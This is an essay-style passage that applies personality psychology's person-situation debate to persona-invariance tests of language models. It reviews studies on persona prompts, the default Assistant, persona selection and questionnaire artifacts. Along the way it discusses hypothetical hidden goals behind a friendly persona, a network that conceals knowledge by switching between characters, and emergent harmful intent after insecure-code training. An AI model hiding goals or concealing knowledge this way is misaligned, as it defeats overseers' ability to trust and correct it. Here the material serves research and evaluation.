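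A situation can also be relevant to several traits. Funder mentions preliminary research in which situations that gave people a chance to talk brought out agreeable, intimate and socially skilled behaviour as well as talkativeness. If Nora says little at the lunch, she may be shy, unfriendly or bored, and one relevant situation may not be enough to tell which.

### The situation as the person sees it

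Researchers who study consistency have to decide which situations count as different. Mischel and Shoda distinguish nominal situations, which are places or activities such as a dining hall, from psychological ones, which are defined by features that matter to the people in them, such as being teased by another child. The situations in the summer-camp study were psychological.

Nora's silence in the library and at the funeral may not show that she is quiet in general, even though these are different nominal situations. She may see both as places where talking would disturb people. If so, we have observed her twice in much the same psychological situation, which is evidence of temporal stability but little evidence that she is quiet elsewhere. Or she may see them as quite different, because she was concentrating in the library and grieving at the funeral. Her silences then had different causes,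 and we have no reason to attribute them to a single trait.

How a person sees a situation can differ from how most people would describe it. In 1981, Jack and Jeanne Block distinguished three levels of a situation, which Sherman illustrates with a college lecture. The temperature of the room is a physical fact, nearly everyone would agree that the lecture involves intellectual content, and whether it is boring depends on the student.

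In *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency*, Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010) compared the second and third levels using the students' reports of their daily lives. On each of the four visits, students wrote a short note about what they had been doing at a set time the day before, such as taking a midterm or making dinner. They sorted 81 statements about the situation into nine piles, from least to most characteristic, and did the same with 67 statements about their behaviour. Other raters sorted the situation statements using only the student's note.

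Four situations make six pairs. For each pair, the researchers correlated the two descriptions of the situation to measure similarity and the two descriptions of behaviour to measure consistency. Sherman's dissertation, which reprints the study, gives the results:

- Two descriptions of behaviour by the same student correlated at .41 on average, compared with .23 for all possible pairs in the sample.
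- Students whose situations were more similar by their own descriptions behaved more consistently (*r* = .66).
- Similarity based on the other raters' descriptions also predicted consistency, but less well (*r* = .33).
- When the researchers included both measures of similarity in one analysis, the raters' contribution fell to .06.

The researchers also compared the six pairs of situations within each student. About 87% of students behaved more consistently across situations that they had described as more similar.

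Consistency here means that the same behaviours were most characteristic of a student on two occasions. It does not involve ranking students against each other, so the .66 is not evidence against the low cross-situational correlations that Mischel collected. The .66 may also be too high, because students described a situation and their behaviour in it during the same visit, and a student in a good mood might have described both favourably. The raters' .33 is less open to this problem, but the raters worked from only a brief note, which probably made their descriptions less accurate. The fall to .06 therefore doesn't prove that a situation matters only as the person sees it.

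In an earlier experiment, in 2004, Michael Furr and Funder kept the outward situation constant. Participants twice sat on a couch with a stranger of the opposite sex for five minutes. Those who saw the two meetings as more different behaved less consistently. Their perceptions may have influenced their behaviour, but they may also have judged the meetings different because they had acted differently in them.

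Some evidence suggests that people also compare situations by their strength and relevance. In *Personality Consistency and Situational Influences on Behavior*, employees repeatedly reported their personality, their situation and how much they had helped at work beyond their duties. Those who expressed their personality more consistently also helped more consistently, partly because they saw their situations as more alike in strength and relevance to their traits.

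To test whether Nora is shy, a psychologist could observe her at several lunches, parties and meetings where people are free to speak or stay silent, and where she sees a chance to talk to strangers. The psychologist would also need to observe others there, because whether Nora is shy depends on how she differs from them. But the others may see those occasions differently, which would make it unclear whether they are in the same situation as Nora.

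Comparing Nora only with people who see the lunch as she does would not solve the problem, because her way of seeing it may be part of her personality. In another study in the dissertation, Sherman found that people prone to negative emotions tended to see their situations more negatively, and that extraverts were more likely to believe they were the centre of attention. If Nora is shy, she may see an ordinary lunch as an ordeal. Comparing her only with people who see it the same way would remove some of the difference the psychologist wants to measure.

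Sherman argues that researchers should also describe situations independently of the person in them. If situations existed only in people's perceptions, he writes, the person side would already have won the person-situation debate.

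## Whether a persona prompt is like a situation

In a persona-invariance test, the network takes Nora's place, and "answer as a pirate" takes the place of a lunch with new colleagues.

A persona prompt resembles a situation in that the input changes while something underneath stays fixed. A network has the same weights whether it is prompted to act as a doctor or a pirate. In Mischel and Shoda's theory, Anna has the same connections between thoughts and feelings in a quiet office and a chatty one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, treat the roles they assign to language models as situational cues, like the "if" in an if-then signature.

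Persona prompts, like situations, can be strong or weak. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied which tasks a network chooses when it portrays different characters. Their "slacker" prompt describes someone who likes quick factual questions and dreads long proofs. This prompt is strong for task choice because any network that follows it will choose much the same tasks. The choices therefore reveal little about the network, just as stopping at a red light reveals little about a driver. But the prompt is weak for hedging because it doesn't mention how much the character hedges.

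### Network, character and situation

Nora is still herself when she goes to lunch, but a language model given a persona prompt plays a character, such as a pirate. The pirate has his own traits and faces his own situations, like a storm or a question about treasure. Persona tests therefore involve three layers (network, character and situation), while the psychologists had two (person and situation).

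The earlier example of the hedging pirate ran two of these layers together. The user asked the doctor about a mole and the pirate about treasure, so the question changed along with the character. Both questions also had uncertain answers, which may be why both replies were full of hedges. Suppose a researcher asks each character some questions with uncertain answers and some that the character can answer for certain, and counts the share of sentences that contain a hedge:

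| | Uncertain answer | Certain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 50% | 30% |
| Pirate | 50% | 0% |

The second column shows that the two characters have different if-then patterns. The doctor hedges partly out of habit, while the pirate hedges only when he doesn't know the answer. If the researcher had asked only the uncertain questions, both would have hedged equally, and the researcher might have attributed the hedging to the network rather than to the characters.

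Other papers apply the terms "person" and "situation" to language models differently. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) treats the personality-related representations inside the network as the "person" and the concrete context in which it responds as the "situation". *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) stays closer to what social psychologists meant by a situation. It was inspired by experiments in which incidental things, such as the smell of cinnamon rolls or the noise of a lawnmower, seemed to change how helpful people were.

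*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) separates the character from the network more sharply. It argues that a character emerges from a conversation in which the user and the model each try to predict the other, and that several models can take turns sustaining the same character. If that is right, it makes sense to study how one persona, such as a pirate, varies across networks, as well as how one network varies across personas.

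### Few individuals, but exact repeats

Psychologists can compare hundreds of people, but researchers who compare networks often have only a handful. If they compare five networks on two unrelated behaviours, chance will produce a correlation beyond ±.88 about one time in twenty. With fifty people, the threshold is ±.28.

Networks are also less independent of each other than people are, because developers train them on much of the same text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared how three networks from different developers represent a long list of roles, such as "ghost" and "consultant". The main dimension along which the roles differed was nearly the same in all three networks, with correlations above .92. But a feature these networks share may not be common to networks in general, just as a trait shared by three siblings may not be common to all people. One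 remedy is to compare networks with their own pre-trained versions.

Networks are much easier to study in another respect. *Where is the Mind?* explains that when a conversation moves from one computer to another, the network is usually run through the whole transcript again. This recreates the same internal states, apart from tiny rounding differences. A researcher can therefore bring a network to the same point in a conversation a thousand times and change a single word. Nobody can do that with Nora, because she will remember the first lunch when she arrives at the second.

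Unlike a student's punctuality on successive Mondays, replies to an identical prompt differ only because the program picks words partly at random. Averaging a thousand replies removes that randomness but still covers just one situation. Mischel and Peake's objection to Epstein, that he had averaged over occasions when he should have averaged over situations, would apply even more strongly here.

### An actor in different roles

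If Nora is quiet at lunch and loud at a party, both are facts about Nora, and the change counts against calling her quiet in general. An actor who plays a timid clerk on Monday and a boastful pirate on Tuesday shows skill, but we learn almost nothing about whether the actor is timid.

Some things carry over from role to role. An actor who speaks no French can't improvise in French as any character. Actors can also bring their own concerns on stage. Marks and colleagues imagine an actor who has Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. They call an actor who distorts a character this way unfaithful, and an actor who sets personal goals aside while in character faithful. If Hamlet, the clerk and the pirate all argued for higher pay for actors, we would attribute the plea to the actor. Watching a faithful actor in more roles would teach us about the actor's range but nothing about the actor's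 personal goals.

A persona prompt may not always produce a full change of role. *Where is the Mind?* distinguishes deep personas from shallow roles that sit on top of them, and cites work on networks told to be Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The network still refuses harmful requests when the Assistant merely plays Voldemort, but not when researchers induce the character more deeply. If a behaviour persists across fifty prompts of the shallow kind, that may only show that the Assistant persona remained active throughout.

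We can meet an actor after the show, but to observe a network out of character, a researcher would need a condition in which it portrays nobody in particular.

### Looking for a neutral condition

A chat model with no persona prompt is still portraying the Assistant. Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma-3-27B's task preferences with no persona prompt and again with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant," and the two sets of preferences correlated at .975.

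Lu and colleagues mapped this default character's position relative to others. They had three networks play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts, for 1,200 answers per role. As a network generates text, it also produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over each role's answers, which made each role a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then looked for the directions in which the points were most spread out.

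Depending on the network, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variance. The most important one had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end, 3% of the roles' range from the edge. On the next nine directions it was closer to the middle, between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearest edge.

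The Assistant is therefore at an extreme of the dimension on which characters differ most. Using it as the baseline is a bit like treating the library as Nora's normal setting and everything she does elsewhere as a departure from it. The average of all the roles would not be a neutral baseline either, because it depends on which roles are included, and Lu and colleagues drew up their list with the help of another language model.

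The researchers defined the "Assistant Axis" as the direction from the average role to the default Assistant, and tested it by shifting a network's activations along it. Without a shift, Qwen 3 32B's output gave its name as Qwen even when the prompt assigned it the role of a debugger. With a shift away from the Assistant, the output gave its name as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

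The default can also move without a persona prompt. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play users in long conversations. The networks stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in a network's position on the axis. So a change in the situation can change the character, which makes the second and third layers hard to separate. People's moods also change with the conversation, but we usually still consider them the same person.

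The network before post-training is another candidate for a neutral condition. It has no fixed default speaker, but it will still portray whichever speaker the text suggests. When Lu and colleagues pushed pre-trained networks towards the Assistant end of the axis, the networks wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful humans. The Assistant seems to have developed from characters that pre-trained networks could already portray.

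*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found that the Assistant can serve as a reference point even if it isn't neutral. One network, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote short news summaries as 22 characters and then judged, as each character, whether it had written a given summary. For distinctive characters such as the pirate, the best predictor of the answer was usually the network's uncertainty about the text as that character relative to its uncertainty as the Assistant. G. tried 22 other characters in the Assistant's place, and none worked as well across the distinctive characters. But when the judge was the Assistant or a character much like it, neither the Assistant nor the pre-trained network was a good reference.

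Like networks, people have no known neutral condition, because even being home alone is a situation. Psychologists sample many situations instead, and researchers can do the same with a network's characters, as long as they say which ones they sampled.

### The persona selection model

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues explains more specifically what a persona prompt does. On this account, a language model learns many characters in pre-training, and post-training is evidence about which one the Assistant is. Each training example raises the probability of characters who would have given the response it contains and lowers that of the rest.

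Suppose that, before post-training, the Assistant is 90% likely to be an honest programmer and 10% likely to be a malicious one. Developers train the network on an answer that contains a hidden security flaw. An honest programmer would write such an answer 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. The probability that the Assistant is malicious therefore rises to about 85%. If the user had asked for flawed code, say for a class on security, both programmers would probably have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed near 10%.

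The numbers are invented, but both effects have been observed. Networks trained to write insecure code have produced text expressing a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This broader change did not appear when researchers altered the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code.

On this model, post-training produces a range of possible Assistants, and the text of a conversation narrows that range by giving further evidence about who is speaking. A persona prompt therefore helps to select a character, as training does. That counts against treating the prompt as a situation, because a lunch with new colleagues does not select who Nora is. The network seems more like whatever produces people, so Nora is better compared to the character.

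Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the whole story. They describe several views of what might lie behind it, and each implies something different about behaviour that survives a change of persona:

| View | Behind the Assistant | What should survive a change of persona |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | A network with goals of its own, possibly very unlike human ones | Behaviour that serves those goals |
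| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character appears | The overall effect of its choices |
| Operating system | A neutral simulator without goals | Gaps in knowledge and skill, content filters, and traits that leak from the Assistant |
| Actor | Another human-like character who plays the Assistant | The actor's own aims, if the actor is unfaithful |
| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant appears | The way events tend to turn out |

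People who discuss AI often draw a language model as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network could in principle drop the mask in unusual circumstances, so a test with ordinary tasks might miss the network's goals altogether.

A router could conceal knowledge by switching between honest characters. Suppose developers train a network to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, so a researcher who tested each for dishonesty would find none, even though the system as a whole is hiding something. If a persona prompt fixed the speaker as Alice, the concealment might disappear.

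Gilg and colleagues looked for one sign of a shoggoth, a single agent with steady preferences behind every character. Such an agent's preferences might leave a common trace in all the characters. They compared the default Assistant with six prompted characters, including a mathematician and a deliberately evil one. They trained simple programs to predict a character's choices from the network's activations, then applied each program to the other characters. The errors leaned towards the preferences of the character the program had been trained on, and not especially towards the Assistant's.

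A program trained on the Assistant's choices predicted the evil character's choices at .24, although the two characters' preferences correlated at −.15. The network seems to represent "this is a task I'd choose" in a partly similar way for both characters. These results are evidence against a hidden Assistant under every character, at least in Gemma-3-27B, but weaker evidence against a shoggoth whose preferences resemble none of the seven characters' preferences. The programs barely transferred in a larger network that the researchers had trained to act as a sadist.

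### A coin flip in the user's words

Marks and colleagues also report an experiment in which the network continues a user's message, rather than speaking as the Assistant or a character from a persona prompt. The user writes that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request, a harmless one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose or a harmful one that it tends to avoid. The message breaks off just before the result. Since the user is still speaking and the coin is presumably fair, a neutral predictor should give heads and tails about the same probability.

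In the printed example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. The remaining 11% went to other continuations of the sentence. The model leaned the same way across 50 versions of the message, which combined five preferred and five avoided tasks and switched which one went with heads. The pre-trained version usually gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities.

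This result rules out the strictest version of the operating-system view, on which a chat model is still purely a predictor of text. The other views are all consistent with it. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the narrative view, it has learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. A looser operating-system view explains the result as "persona leakage", meaning that the Assistant's traits affect text that isn't supposed to be in the Assistant's voice.

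*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the experiment on 13 chat models from three families and their pre-trained versions. Nguyen used 100 pairs of tasks and switched which task came first, in case a network favours the first option. The pre-trained networks split almost evenly between the two tasks. Most of the chat models favoured the harmless task, and larger ones usually favoured it more strongly. Qwen 2.5 14B gave it about 83%, while Llama 3.1 8B gave it only about 54%. One small Gemma model slightly favoured the other task, and Nguyen could not find a reason.

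The lean seems to be connected with the Assistant. Nguyen asked six of the models directly which task they would rather do, and the harmful tasks that the Assistant avoided most strongly tended to produce the largest lean (*r* = .62 for the six models combined). In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the lean appeared during a stage of post-training that teaches the model which of two replies to give. When Nguyen tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that others had trained to give reckless advice about money or sports, the probability of the harmless task fell to about 42%.

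The networks probably had not simply learned that users want harmless things. Safety training contains many harmful requests, so a network that learned about users from it should predict more harmful requests. The users in the reckless-advice training made ordinary requests, yet the lean changed.

This suggests that behaviour can persist when the speaker changes and still come from a character, but it doesn't prove it, because training a network to give reckless advice changes its weights as well as its Assistant. Nguyen concludes that the results don't distinguish leakage from a preference built into the predictor. He proposes repeating the experiment on networks that developers have trained into quite different characters, to see whether the preference changes with the character.

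## What a persona-invariance test can and cannot show about a network

If the Assistant's preferences can affect text the model writes in the user's voice, they can also affect text it writes as a pirate. A researcher has to rule out this explanation and several others before attributing behaviour that persists across personas to the network.

### The inference

Suppose a researcher collects borderline requests, such as how to open a lock without the key, and has a network answer them as a teacher, a pirate and a lawyer. It refuses 40% of them in every role. The researcher might reason as follows:

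1. The network refuses equally often under all the personas.
2. The personas differ in ways that should change how often they refuse.
3. Nothing else explains why the rate stays the same.
4. Therefore, the tendency to refuse 40% of such requests belongs to the network.

The conclusion means that the tendency to refuse doesn't depend on which character the network portrays, so we should expect it in untested characters too. This is a stronger claim than that the network's weights produce the refusals, since the weights produce everything that any character says. The premises can make this conclusion likely but not certain, because nobody can list every other explanation.

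Two personas with equal observed refusal rates may still differ. If the researcher uses a different set of 50 requests for each persona, two observed rates of 40% are compatible with a true difference of about 19 percentage points in either direction. The personas may also refuse different requests. The teacher might refuse the question about locks and answer one about tax, while the pirate does the opposite. It helps to give every persona the same requests and compare the answers one by one.

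### Other reasons for the same behaviour

The teacher, the pirate and the lawyer may all be the Assistant with only superficial changes. Sometimes this is obvious. For example, *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), which compares characters built on the same network, describes one that offered to step out of character if the user's problem was real.

Zhang and colleagues found that interviewing a character is a poor way to tell whether its persona changes what a network does or only how it talks. One character, Isolde, is written to put her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and scored 100 out of 100 for expressing her traits. Yet when her persona called for a forceful action, she switched to a more cautious one, and so did the same network without her persona. Across 546 pairings of character and network, how well a character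 expressed its traits in interviews had little or no relation to how often the persona changed its choices.

A better check is to give the network a fuller persona and see whether the character's choices change. This has limits too, because Isolde's persona already included her traits, goals, relationships and memories. Developers can instil a character more deeply through further training, but that changes the weights, so the researcher would be testing a different network.

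Removing the persona would only bring back the default Assistant, so removing the dialogue may be more useful. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats as plain text, without the usual chat formatting, the model continued it as if it were part of a computer file. If a network's refusals disappear in plain text, they probably belonged to the Assistant.

A norm that every character would obey could also explain the sameness. A teacher, a pirate and a lawyer might all refuse to help poison a well, just as nearly everyone is silent at a funeral. *Behavioral Assurance* reports that two characters on one network gave the same core advice and differed only in what they added. This suggests that the network supplies the core, but sensible people also often give similar advice about the same problem. If another network gave the same core advice when playing the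 same two characters, the problem would be the more likely explanation.

It also helps to include characters who would break the norm, and to decide who they are before seeing the results. Zhang and colleagues had a separate AI model judge how forcefully each persona would act in each situation, without seeing the character's actual choice. They could then identify choices where a character went against its persona and did what the network would have done anyway. These made up only 6% to 11% of all choices, depending on the network.

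Researchers can also be wrong about which personas should matter. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) argues that a persona's identity, such as its gender or age, should not affect how a model answers multiple-choice questions in mathematics and similar subjects, but finds that it does.

Norms are a less plausible explanation when the text isn't a conversation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, again as plain text. The model always changed the subject, although someone who had started writing such a list would normally continue it. This looks like an effect of post-training, and running the same text through the pre-trained version would help confirm it.

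A network's answers may also stay the same across personas because of the answer format. *The Chameleon's Limit* had networks answer a personality questionnaire on a five-point scale as each of 1,144 personas. One network, CoSER-Llama-8B, chose the middle option 83.7% of the time. But when it rated moral scenarios as the same personas, also on a five-point scale, it used a wider range of answers than any of the other seven networks, so the questionnaire result alone doesn't show that it is neutral whatever character it plays. Qwen3-4B used the personality scale fairly widely, but on 17 of the 131 moral scenarios it gave the same answer as every persona.

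Researchers can check whether a persona-invariant behaviour depends on the task by rewording the task or changing its format. If the behaviour disappears, they have still found a property of the network, but a much narrower one, such as a habit of choosing the middle option on one questionnaire. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) does a similar check, changing the story around a task to test whether a persona's effects carry over. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites research in which a task's story explained several times more of the variance in behaviour than the persona did.

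Finally, the personas may be too alike. Teachers and lawyers are often careful professionals, so they might refuse equally often even if the network portrayed them perfectly. Personas with different descriptions can also become alike when the network plays them. The personas in *The Chameleon's Limit* had 26 attributes, including political ideology, but ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any network's moral judgements. If another network given the same two persona prompts refuses at different rates as the teacher and as the lawyer, the prompts differed enough, and the first network failed to act on the difference.

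The pre-trained version seems a natural comparison for all of these explanations, but *The Chameleon's Limit* warns that pre-trained networks can't reliably follow an instruction to play a persona. If a pre-trained network refuses equally often as a teacher and as a pirate, it may not be playing either one. A researcher could instead write the opening of a story in which a pirate hears the request and let the network continue it.

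If the refusal rate persists through all these checks, it is reasonable to attribute it to the network, but we still don't know how the network produces it. As in the coin-flip experiment, a preference built into the network and a trait of the Assistant that carries over into every character would give the same result.

### Behaviour that changes with the persona

Under the simple test, whatever changes is also attributed to the personas. *Behavioral Assurance* defends this step by arguing that its characters share an identical build, so only their persona specifications can explain a difference between them. This is true in the sense that nothing else changed, but the difference may still reveal something about the network. For example, salt dissolves in water but not in oil. Only the liquid changed, yet the pattern is a fact about salt, since sand dissolves in neither.

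Networks differ in how strongly they respond to personas. In *Persona Non Grata*, changing the persona affected a small Llama network's performance more than a larger one's, and the Qwen networks were less affected overall. This sensitivity is a property of each network, and researchers can find it only in behaviour that varies with the persona.

Training can also change which parts of a persona matter. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how far this moved a network's choice between two answers before and after post-training. In OLMo-3, an early stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. The persona prompts were the same before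 and after, so the change must have been in the network.

Such differences can exist even when the network accounts for a small share of the variance. In *Stable Personas*, the network accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in self-reported ADHD symptoms, but the average score for personas with moderate symptoms ranged from 15.7 for Claude to 22.1 for GPT OSS. For personas with severe symptoms, it ranged from 25.8 for Llama to 31.3 for Gemini. The highest- and lowest-scoring networks were different in the two groups, as we would expect if each network had its own pattern, although chance may explain some of this.

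### Three networks with the same average

An invented example shows how much the simple test can miss. Suppose the researcher gives the borderline requests to three networks, with these refusal rates:

| | Teacher | Pirate | Lawyer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Network B | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Network C | 40% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

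No network refuses at the same rate under every persona, so none passes the simple test. The networks' ranking also changes from persona to persona. The correlation between refusal rates under any two personas is −.5, the lowest average correlation possible with three personas. Averaging over personas, which was Epstein's remedy for low correlations, makes the networks look identical.

All the variance in the refusal rate comes from the interaction between network and persona. The three networks have the same average, and so do the three personas, so knowing that the character is a pirate doesn't help predict the refusal rate unless we also know which network is playing it. Yet the formula that Chang and colleagues used for EigenBench would attribute 100% of the variance to the persona and none to the network, because the networks' averages are equal.

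Suppose the researcher tries 100 new requests under each persona and gets nearly the same table. Chance typically moves each rate by about 5 percentage points, whereas any two networks differ by at least 20 points under every persona. The researcher could therefore be confident that an unlabelled set of results such as 57%, 44% and 22% came from network A. Each network has a stable and distinctive pattern, even though every average in the table is the same.

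The second set of requests is essential. With only five requests per persona, network A's row would represent three, two and one refusals. Three identical networks could easily produce a table like this by chance.

Real networks are unlikely to balance so exactly, and most will probably differ in their averages too. But the example shows that behaviour can vary with the persona and still be characteristic of the network.

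### Whether any table of responses would do

A sceptic could reply that this makes it too easy to find a property of a network. Every system has some table of if-then responses, including a thermostat and a program that chooses its answers at random. If any table counts as a signature, we learn nothing about a network by finding one.

The objection is right about tables in general, but we can ask more of them. Consider three simple programs:

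- One ignores the persona and refuses 40% of requests at random. It will produce a table, but a different one each time, so we should ask whether the pattern repeats on new questions.
- One refuses more often as a teacher than as a pirate, but so does every other program, by the same amount. The pattern repeats, but it is no more characteristic of this program than of the others, so we should ask whether it is distinctive.
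- One looks up the refusal rate for each persona in a list of arbitrary numbers. Its pattern is stable and distinctive, but it gives us no idea what the program will do as a nurse, so we should ask whether the pattern predicts responses to new personas.

Zhou and colleagues tested the first two of these demands. Post-training might double the effect of a persona's risk tolerance and halve the effect of its gender, so they estimated a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of task. They used 181 questions to estimate the multipliers and then predicted responses to 45 new ones. For OLMo-3, these multipliers predicted responses better than a single multiplier did, and better than the multipliers from any of the six other networks, so its pattern was both repeatable and distinctive. However, the typical prediction error was only about 4% smaller than with a single multiplier, and Qwen2.5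 was the only other network with a statistically clear improvement.

Their study also shows how a pattern can look more stable than it is. When they reworded the prompts, the old and new multipliers correlated at .97 to .99 if the average multiplier was not subtracted first, but only at .15 to .63 if it was. Suppose the multipliers for three attributes are 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 with one wording and 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0 with another. The two sets look almost the same because all the numbers are close to their average of 2, but their differences from that average are exact opposites. Mischel and Shoda avoided a similar problem at the summer camp by measuring each child against the average for each situation.

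Distinctiveness is fairly easy to find. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies networks from one-word answers. It first built a profile for each of 94 networks without giving them a persona. Fourteen of them then answered 31 of the questions as "Ava, a friendly assistant". With each question asked four times, the method picked the right network out of the 94 in 91% of attempts, compared with about 1% for guessing. Ava is hardly different from the Assistant, though, and a network playing a pirate might be harder to identify. The profiles also already covered these questions, so the result shows that the networks' answers are distinctive and repeatable, but not that the patterns extend to new questions.

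We can identify a network without knowing what it is like, just as we can identify a person from a fingerprint without knowing their character. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained networks on exactly the same data and could still tell their text apart. Even a different random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the random choices in training, could be enough. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found that altering obvious cues such as vocabulary made networks harder to identify, although much of the difference remained. A researcher interested in refusals should therefore look for distinctive patterns of refusal, since the words a network uses most may have nothing to do with them.

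Predicting the response to a new persona is the hardest and most informative of the three demands. Zhou and colleagues held out some questions for testing but no personas, and they acknowledge that new identities still need testing.

To run such a test on Network A, the researcher might guess that it refuses most often when the character is responsible for children, and least often when the character's job is to give adults frank advice. The researcher would then write down predicted refusal rates for personas the network has not yet played, such as about 60% for a nursery worker and about 20% for a financial adviser. If the results are close to these predictions, the pattern describes more than the original three numbers. Chemists' knowledge of salt is similarly useful because it lets them predict that salt will dissolve in vinegar, which is mostly water.

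The new personas should not mention the behaviour being tested, because that would make them strong situations for it, as the "slacker" prompt is for task choice. *Consistent but Biased* reports that the persona effects carried over from one story to another came from descriptions whose words matched the available actions.

### Psychology's criteria applied to networks

If we put the network in the person's place and persona prompts in place of situations, we can use psychology's criteria to make the following claims:

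| Criterion | If the evidence meets it, we can say | We still can't say |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | The network's rate of the behaviour holds across the personas tested | That the behaviour is distinctive, or that it doesn't come from the Assistant |
| Cross-situational consistency | The networks keep much the same order from one persona to another | That any network's level stays the same |
| Temporal stability | The network repeats the behaviour under the same prompt | That it behaves similarly under a different prompt |
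| Reliable average over personas | The networks' averages over similar new personas will fall in much the same order | What a network will do under one particular persona |
| Network's share of variance | How much the averages of these networks differ, given these personas | That the rest of the variance belongs to the personas |
| Profile stability | The network has a repeatable pattern of responses to these personas, beyond the average for each persona | Why it has this pattern, or how it will respond to other personas |
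| Prediction for new personas | The pattern extends beyond the personas used to find it | That the researcher's explanation of the pattern is correct |

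## Questionnaire answers and behaviour in language models

All of these criteria require records of what a network does, which take much more effort to collect than questionnaire answers. Many researchers have instead given language models the personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Mischel's complaint about relying on questionnaires therefore applies again, and the link between answers and behaviour may be even weaker in language models than in people, for whom the personality coefficient is .20 to .30.

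### What the scores measure

Suppose a model rates its agreement with "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" from 1 to 5, and answers 4 to both. The second statement describes the opposite of worrying, so its 4 counts as a 2, and the model's average neuroticism score is 3. The model would score 4 and look anxious if the questionnaire contained only statements like the first, or score 2 and look calm if it contained only statements like the second.

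Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that biases like this account for most of the differences between models. They gave 56 chat models a 300-item questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. People who agreed with the statements about worrying tended to disagree with the ones about staying calm, and their average answers to the two sets correlated at −.82. Among the models, the correlation was +.68. Five models gave the same answer to every item.

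If an answer is the sum of a trait, a bias towards one end of the scale and random noise, the bias accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the stable differences between respondents, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five broad traits in the questionnaire, the share was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Tests of behaviour had the same problem. For example, a model that always picks option B will appear to prefer risk if B is always the riskier lottery.

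Such shares depend on who is in the sample, as Golding pointed out about people. Chat models may differ so little in neuroticism that even a moderate bias accounts for most of the variance. The bias was fairly stable within each model, so the questionnaires did detect something about the default Assistant, though not its neuroticism. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) similarly found that answers to repeated questionnaires contain stable information about which model is answering, although models were harder to recognise from their answers in another language.

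### Comparing models' answers with their behaviour

Questionnaires might also fail because they ask about human concerns, such as enjoying parties. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. About half of the main items were reversed, which limits the bias that Meyer and colleagues describe. The 25 models answered every item 30 times. They also replied to 20 ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies.

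The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of .09 with the human ratings. By the conversion used earlier, someone who knew how a model described itself would guess correctly about 54.5% of the time whether people rated it above or below average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at .40, but with so few models even that could be due to chance.

Unreliable ratings cannot explain the gap. The raters' scores were most reliable for guardedness, yet their correlation with the models' self-descriptions on that trait was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. This study is the closest counterpart to the personality coefficient because it compares individual models with one another. The models had no persona prompts, so the results concern the default Assistant.

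Language models' behaviour is consistent enough to predict. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measured how models behaved in concrete scenarios. Within one register, or kind of language use, profiles from two random halves of the scenarios correlated at .93. Profiles from different registers correlated at .76 on average. Yet the models' questionnaire scores differed from their measured behaviour by an average of 22.7 percentage points.

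### Personas that change the answers

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a persona prompt changes what a model does as well as how it describes itself. They used 12 chat models and questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

They also adapted several behavioural tests from psychology. To measure risk-taking, they had a model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, where some cards earned points and others lost them. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model to answer a moral dilemma, then repeated the question with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

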